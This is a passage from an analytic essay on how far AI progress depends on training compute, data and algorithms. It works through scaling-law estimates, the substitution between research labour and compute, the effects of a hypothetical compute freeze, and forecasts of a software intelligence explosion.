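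Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effects of algorithms and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text dataset, then trained models on different combinations, such as a recent recipe with old text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss on one fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text.

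At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. Data supplied about two thirds of that improvement on a logarithmic scale, though most studies would call all of it algorithmic.

The 2019 starting date favours data, because the transformer was already two years old. If the experiment had started in 2016, the transformer, the biggest change in Gundlach's table, would have counted as a model improvement. The runs were also about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's and used only public recipes and text, so they don't show how much leading companies gained from private recipes and data. Benchmark scores are also noisier than loss, although Patel and Han repeated runs to reduce this.

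Other evidence on data is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Li and others in which a newly filtered collection of web text was about ten times as efficient as older ones, most of which were within a factor of three of each other. They considered such estimates too uncertain to include in their total. A gain as large as the one Patel and Han found would more than close Gundlach and colleagues' remaining gap of 6.5.

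Better data also depends partly on compute. Developers test many mixtures of text before a large run, and some use other models to filter or write the text. That computation usually appears in neither the run's FLOP nor the "data" share.

### The fall in loss during 2026

These studies all cover models from 2025 or earlier. The main evidence about 2026 is Pachocki's published record of pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute.

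The 2020 scaling law gives a rough idea of how large a departure this is. With an exponent of 0.05, fivefold annual growth in compute cuts loss by about 8% a year, or 0.07 from a starting point of 0.9. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026, less than a third of that, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, more than twice that. To get the later rate from compute alone, OpenAI would have had to enlarge its runs about 45-fold in a year. Its total computing capacity has been growing far more slowly, so it would also have had to put a much larger share of its chips into a single run. The exponent comes from text other than OpenAI's code, so these numbers are only a guide. If part of the loss is irreducible, the required compute would be higher.

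Better methods are an obvious possible explanation for the difference. One METR employee, speaking personally in a reaction that Mowshowitz collected, thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and notes that GPT-5.5 had a similar loss to GPT-4.5.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the methods and extra compute it had accumulated, perhaps in several steps over the following months. On this view, the slow years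 and the fast months are parts of one process. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it in its report.

The averages fit quite well with the idea that the seven-fold acceleration is mostly delayed progress. From late 2022 to late 2026, METR's two rates average about 0.047 a year, which is twice the slow rate but below the 0.07 that the old scaling law would predict for fivefold growth. If the idea is right, the acceleration should fade once OpenAI has used up what it had stored, and a few more models would help to settle this. We still wouldn't know how to divide the gain between research and compute, since OpenAI would have been storing up both.

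Part of it could also come from how the loss is measured. The test text is code, and a developer that puts more code into its training text will get a lower loss on code even if its models are no better at predicting anything else. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may lead to pretraining gains. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has not published the training text or compute used for each point.

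Broader measures of capability did not break from their trend when loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a research note of December 5, suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a capability index scores what the model achieves after writing a long answer. A model with a much better loss could therefore gain less capability than expected if it used the extra tokens less well. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says such notes get less review than its research reports.

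Capability had already improved with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, one of its early reasoning models. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. By Epoch AI's estimate, that extra training used at most 30% of the original compute, so OpenAI's models improved a great deal with very few 1% increases in compute.

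Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also separates progress in pretraining from progress overall. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

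### Leading models with less compute

Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on the day of Kaplan's article that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

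Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. A frontier Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have added no trials, since it would have been at least 162 successive 1% increases short of the record. It would also have used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023. If progress had depended on the largest training run in the way Davidson's unit requires, models of that size should not have been at the frontier three years later.

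"Most" allows for exceptions, and Mythos 5 may be one: the LessWrong post on model sizes put it at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. McCandlish was also describing single training runs, so his figure excludes experiments and perhaps the training of other models that supplied data. But he is in a position to know, and his statement fits the earlier evidence about GPT-5. It is also in tension with the secret-sauce study's conclusion that leadership at the frontier depends mainly on training compute. That conclusion may have been right for the models the study covered and become less accurate in 2026.

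Anthropic was not short of compute, having spent almost $10 billion on it in a single quarter. Some of that went into finding better methods, and this is the largest complication in dividing progress between compute and algorithms. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress depends on both inputs:

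software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If labour stays the same and research compute triples, software progress becomes 1.6 times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and that counting this compute lowers AI's share below half.

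The exponents are assumptions, though he says his main result doesn't depend on this particular equation. In the earlier example, compute directly accounted for 59% of the year's progress and better methods for 41%. If 45% of the progress from better methods is attributed to research compute, compute's total share rises to about 78%.

Davidson's general idea that compute drives progress therefore looks stronger than it does from the figures for training runs alone. But his choice to measure progress by the largest run looks weaker, because it leaves out the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

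## Would progress stop if the largest run stopped growing?

If every developer agreed never to train a system with more compute than Grok 4, Davidson's compute forecasts would put the probability of AGI ever arriving at zero, because no more trials would occur. His overall estimate would stay above zero because it also includes forecasts based on calendar years and researcher-years. With his original weights, updated for the failures so far, a freeze would lower the probability of AGI by 2036 to 2.2%, from 5.1% on the middle path.

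This imaginary freeze is a good test of whether compute causes progress or merely grows alongside it. If better methods come mostly from having more compute, progress would nearly stop. If compute and research are complements, progress would slow, and each extra researcher would help less than the one before. If research can replace compute, enough extra research would make up for the missing growth in compute.

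The answer depends on whether only the largest run stops growing or research compute does too. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller final run, which suggests that progress can continue for a while without a new largest run. But OpenAI was rapidly adding chips for experiments at the time. Most of the evidence below concerns the case where both stop growing.

### One input fixed, the other growing

The elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. If σ is zero, the company needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

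The usual formula keeps σ constant:

pace of progress = [s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour and s is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^s × L^(1−s). Let K and L both be 1 today and s be one half. If compute then stays fixed while labour grows, the pace of progress, relative to today's, is:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
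|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

A modest increase in labour gives similar results in most columns, but a large increase gives very different results. σ is therefore hard to estimate from ordinary experience, which doesn't include thousandfold increases in the number of researchers.

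Davidson's formula for converting research into compute, A = R^a × C^b, assumes that σ is 1, so a doubling of research is worth the same number of doublings of compute however scarce compute is. If total researcher-years keep growing by 11% a year and one doubling of them is worth five of compute, research alone brings progress worth 52 compute trials a year. If it is worth ten, as faster algorithmic progress would suggest, the figure is 105. Growth in the largest run has been adding 162 a year. Under his formula, a freeze would therefore remove more than half of the progress but leave a good deal of it.

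### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so the paper could look at how far the companies shifted towards compute.

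Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labour an easy substitute for compute, but their alternative estimate is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless they also got more experiments.

The estimates differ because the baseline counts operations and the alternative counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Operations got cheaper, and the companies bought so many more of them that compute took a growing share of their spending. Buyers behave this way when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to salaries. Since the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably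 can't easily replace the experiments with more staff.

The second estimate is weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so only the number of employees can respond to prices. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that the final training of released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending that year.

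The baseline isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the second of these results qualitatively similar, but it is on the other side of 1, where a ceiling on the pace of progress appears. (With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 325 times today's pace, so in practice it might not matter for a long time.)

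In the alternative model, the supply of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute. If the largest runs stopped growing while companies kept buying chips for research, researchers could do more of these experiments every year. So an agreement that capped only the largest run might speed up the search for better methods, even though this is the model in which that search depends most on compute.

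### Davidson's later view

Davidson returned to the question in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional hardware. The main objection is that the systems would run short of compute for experiments. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated σ at about 0.7 for American manufacturing, and at that value even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Economists' estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to a maximum of between roughly 2 and 100 times.

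Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research, probably between 0.83 and 1. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their data also cover the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. He finds a ceiling below ten implausible because unlimited talent could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and speed up every part of the software.

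Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and more efficient methods let them run more experiments on the same chips. If efficiency doubles, so does the number of experiments they can run at a given level of capability. A sceptic might answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

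That seems a good reply to anyone who thinks near-frontier experiments are indispensable. It is a weaker reply to a milder position, because total research compute grew throughout the period and nobody has seen what happens when it stops growing.

The ceilings also depend heavily on the assumption that compute and labour matter equally today. With σ at 0.83, the ceiling is 32 if s is one half, but only 3 if s is 0.8, and over 3,000 if s is 0.2. Nobody knows s well enough to choose between these ceilings.

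Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. That rise would be worth about 1,157 compute trials if measured in effective compute, but none under his 2021 definition.

### Can researchers find better methods on small models?

If researchers can find a better method with a few small experiments, research depends much less on compute than if they have to test every idea at close to the scale of the largest run.

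The history is mixed on whether progress depends on larger runs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, recalls a 2012 Google system that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to classify cats. A year later, another team did the same task with only two processor cores and four graphics chips. But Kaplan's mistaken advice on balancing model size and text came partly from experiments on models that were too small, and it took Hoffmann's 400 models to correct it.

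Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small experiments mostly fail because researchers tune them badly. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before a training run. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

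The team then tried to find a scaling law using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. With four combinations of settings at each size, they found no law. With 64, they found one, but it predicted larger models poorly. With 256, it was accurate. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics chip, so 256 of them would take that chip less than eleven days. As a test, the team used small models to work out where to put normalization layers, which keep a network's internal numbers in a manageable range. They reached the answer that large models now use, which had taken the field years to settle.

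This makes small-scale research look more promising, though their largest test model had only 268 million parameters. They also found that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the exact loss, so small runs are better for ranking methods than for predicting results. Their approach covers changes to the model, but research on training data probably needs different techniques, and data may account for much of the recent gain in efficiency.

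Finding a method and benefiting from it can also take very different amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the transformer's advantage appears only in large runs. Under a freeze, researchers could still discover such methods, but nobody could train the larger models that would benefit most from them.

### What a slowdown would do to task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's measure of task length if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

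task length = F(A × C)

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means ideas get harder to find. Researchers don't appear in the second equation, so it represents the view that compute drives progress.

Both task length and OpenAI's total research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If training and experiments take fixed shares of that compute, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would halve task-length growth.

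They checked one part of this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the logarithm of task length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and 1% more compute increased task length by about 0.45%. The trend flattened a little at the highest levels of compute. For most of the models, they inferred task length from other benchmarks instead of measuring it.

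For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Compared with simply extending the old trend, AI systems reach these milestones later:

| Length of task for a person | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

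Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. If the line really does flatten at the top, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

A complete freeze would be far worse, but even in this model progress would not stop at once. With E fixed, researchers would still find new ideas, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 1 and methods were improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, when the freeze began. Efficiency would rise 2.3-fold in the first year and 13.5-fold in ten years, instead of the 275,000-fold expected at the old rate. After those ten years, AI systems would be able to complete tasks about three times as long as when the freeze began.

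Adding researchers to the model changes the result only slightly. With the paper's estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth cuts the growth of task length by 45% instead of 50%. If compute stood still while OpenAI's staff kept growing by 60% a year, task length would eventually double about every five years, compared with every seven months in the past.

These numbers assume that compute drives progress, so they can't be evidence that it does. Any input that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, including staff, would have fitted the trend. More recent data also fit the model somewhat less well. Task length now seems to double about every three and a half months, so if compute is the driver, its growth rate should have roughly doubled too. OpenAI's computing capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, which is a much smaller acceleration. Either the newer estimates of task length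 are too high, or something besides compute has sped up.

### Developers with fewer chips

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers offer a partial natural experiment. In 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, and they are the strongest models whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers built them on modest budgets. MiniMax's reported research compute cost about 1/35 of what OpenAI spent in 2024, and Z.ai's cost about 1/23.

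This is consistent with compute mattering a great deal, though many people take it as evidence that compute matters less than American companies think. A large gap in compute produces a fairly short lag. Suppose training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be only ten months behind. If methods never improved and all progress came from compute, it would be 17 months behind.

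The gap in performance may also shrink while the gap in compute stays the same. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies whose training runs grow exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, successive 1% increases in compute cut total loss by less and less, which fits this argument, but small differences in loss can still matter a lot in practice.

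Distillation is the most serious confounder, because a company that trains on Claude's answers, as MiniMax may have done, also benefits from Anthropic's compute. Chinese developers also read American research, and they can rent chips abroad or use ones they bought before the rules tightened. They are therefore like a control group that has received some of the treatment.

The Chinese evidence shows that a developer can follow the frontier closely with far fewer chips. It is much weaker evidence about a freeze that covers everyone, because then nobody would have a larger model to copy. Compute also kept growing in China. The Qwen models even suggest that compute matters, since extra compute lengthened the tasks they could complete by about the same percentage as it did for Meta's models.

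### Hooker's case against scale

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known recent case against scale in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which develops her earlier work on compute thresholds. She points out that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She also found that a growing number of large models on a public leaderboard of open models scored below the best small one.

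Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions, distillation and letting models reason before they answer. In her view, methods determine how much a developer gets from each unit of compute, and the relationship between compute and performance changes too quickly to extrapolate. She also objects that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her as calling the results "murky or inconsistent" for the tasks people care about. Lourie and colleagues offer some support for this, citing an earlier study of theirs in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

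Her examples compare parameters, which are a poor guide to training compute. Meta trained the small Llama 3 models on the same body of text as the large ones. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, two and a half times as much as training GPT-3 took.

The examples also compare newer models with older ones. They show that methods improved, but a developer with the new methods could still have gained by using more compute, as Meta did with its 405-billion-parameter model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives a reason to expect a limit on how far small models can catch up. It distinguishes what a small model misses only because it has seen too little data from what it would not learn even with unlimited data. If the second category is large, freezing model size would put some abilities permanently out of reach, at least for a given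 kind of network.

The success of small models may also depend on large ones. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that "the models have to first get larger before they can get smaller". In Karpathy's account, large models learn to reason from messy text, then help turn it into cleaner training material from which smaller models can learn the same skills. If so, Hooker's small models perform well partly because of earlier scaling. Karpathy was not replying to Hooker, but his argument fits her evidence at least as well as hers does.

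Some researchers have drawn the opposite lesson from their own work. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford designing clever network structures by hand, until a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat them in early 2021.

Events since Hooker's essay support part of her argument. The Claude models that reached the frontier in 2026 with less compute than Grok 4 show that a larger run isn't the only way to make progress. But developers have kept buying compute very quickly, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling is a dying method. Her evidence is strongest against treating compute as a fixed measure of capability, but it doesn't show how long the field could keep advancing if nobody could scale up again.

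### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do AI research could make progress less dependent on compute by supplying abundant labour, or more dependent on it because these systems run on chips.

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need chips to run. Whitfill and Wu put the number of AI researchers at A × K/c, where A is the efficiency of the software, K is the compute available to run them and c is the compute each one needs. A company with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between more AI researchers and more experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four shortages that could slow such a company: human labour for the tasks AI can't do, compute for experiments, compute to run the AI researchers, and compute to train their successors.

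Better software reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher, so more of them can run on the same number of chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. That is worth about one compute trial, even though the largest training run didn't grow.

Whether gains like this are self-reinforcing depends on σ, which measures how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the two are complements, additional AI researchers soon lack the compute to run experiments. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if φ, which describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones, is above 1. They find a φ above 1 implausible because even a fixed human staff would then be enough to cause this acceleration. If labour and compute are substitutes,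 the condition is much easier to meet, because growth in the number of AI researchers also contributes to the acceleration.

Estimates of the returns to research are fairly favourable to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Researchers use r for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and nothing else limits it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, but describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. Davidson concedes that estimates of r are too high if some methods improved only because training runs kept growing, though he expects the correction to be small. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance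 that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

The first real evidence came in 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Davidson (2026) infers in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour from AI roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that a bottleneck somewhat later is still plausible.

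The inference holds only if AI labour caused the speed-up. On the forum LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 isn't the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. Anthropic was also buying far more compute, so its speed-up is weak evidence of how fast AI researchers could advance with the chips they already have.

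If AI could advance quickly without larger training runs, capping the size of runs would no longer limit what AI systems can do. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and wait at each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan supports developing shared measures, but thinks loss has drawbacks that a complete system would have to address.
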